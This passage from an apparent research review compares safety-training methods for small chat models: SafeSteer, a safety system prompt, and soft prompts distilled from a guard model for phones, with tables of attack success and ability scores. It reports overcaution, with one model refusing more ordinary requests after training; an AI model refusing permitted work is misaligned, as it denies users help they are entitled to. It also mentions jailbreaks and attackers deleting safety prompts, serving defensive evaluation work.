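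The table shows average attack success on seven safety tests. The last column gives the results for the untrained models with a two-sentence system prompt, which calls the model a "safety-conscious assistant" and tells it never to produce harmful content.

| Model | Original | After SafeSteer | Original with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
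| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The simple safety prompt did better than the training in three of the four models, although the researchers included it only to show that it is a weaker teacher than the refusal direction. But an attacker who controls the system prompt can delete the safety prompt, and a persona might conflict with it.

After the training, Qwen3 4B refused 4.0% of 805 ordinary requests, up from 2.2%, while the Llama models' refusal rates hardly changed. These requests don't sound dangerous, so the test may miss refusals of harmless requests that do. General ability stayed about the same when the models always picked the most probable token. With random sampling, though, Llama 3.2 3B's average score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 35.4 to 23.8.

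*SafeSteer* didn't test the trained models with personas, and its four models were ordinary chat models, not compressed copies. The method also requires a model that can already refuse, so it may not help a student model that never learned to.

### Learned prompts for phones

A product can also use a second model, called a guard, to check each reply and replace unsafe ones with a refusal. This works well but roughly doubles the memory needed, which is a serious problem on a phone. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues train a small addition to the main model that imitates the main model and guard together (*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, 2026).

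The addition is a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 learned vectors that the program places before the user's message. It acts like a system prompt but doesn't correspond to any words. During training, the model writes a reply and the guard judges whether it is safe. Training adjusts the soft prompt, but not the model's weights, so that the model keeps its safe replies and gives a fixed refusal in place of unsafe ones.

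All four models in the study had 1 to 3 billion parameters and 4-bit weights, so they closely resemble models that people run on phones. On HarmBench, the soft prompt improved the safety scores of Gemma 2B and Llama 3B by about 20%, while using less than 1% more memory and less than 10% more computation. On a collection of jailbreaks, two Llama models improved by more than 5%. The guard used in training and the judge used in testing come from the same family, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

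Alfarra and colleagues measured the cost in usefulness on a smartphone. They trained soft prompts with two different measures of the distance between the model and the guarded system:

| Version | Instructions followed | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 58.4% | 52.5% |
| Total variation distance | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| KL divergence | 57.0% | 45.1% |

A drop of 4 to 7 points in mathematics is larger than 4-bit rounding usually causes, although they call the loss minimal. Neither test measures refusals of harmless requests.

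The safety tests didn't include ordinary personas, which could be a particular problem for this method. A soft prompt and a persona prompt both work by changing what the model reads before the user's message, and the soft prompt was trained without a persona there. An enthusiastic persona might weaken the soft prompt, or the soft prompt might make the persona dull. A developer can check by adding the build with the soft prompt to the test above and running it under every persona.
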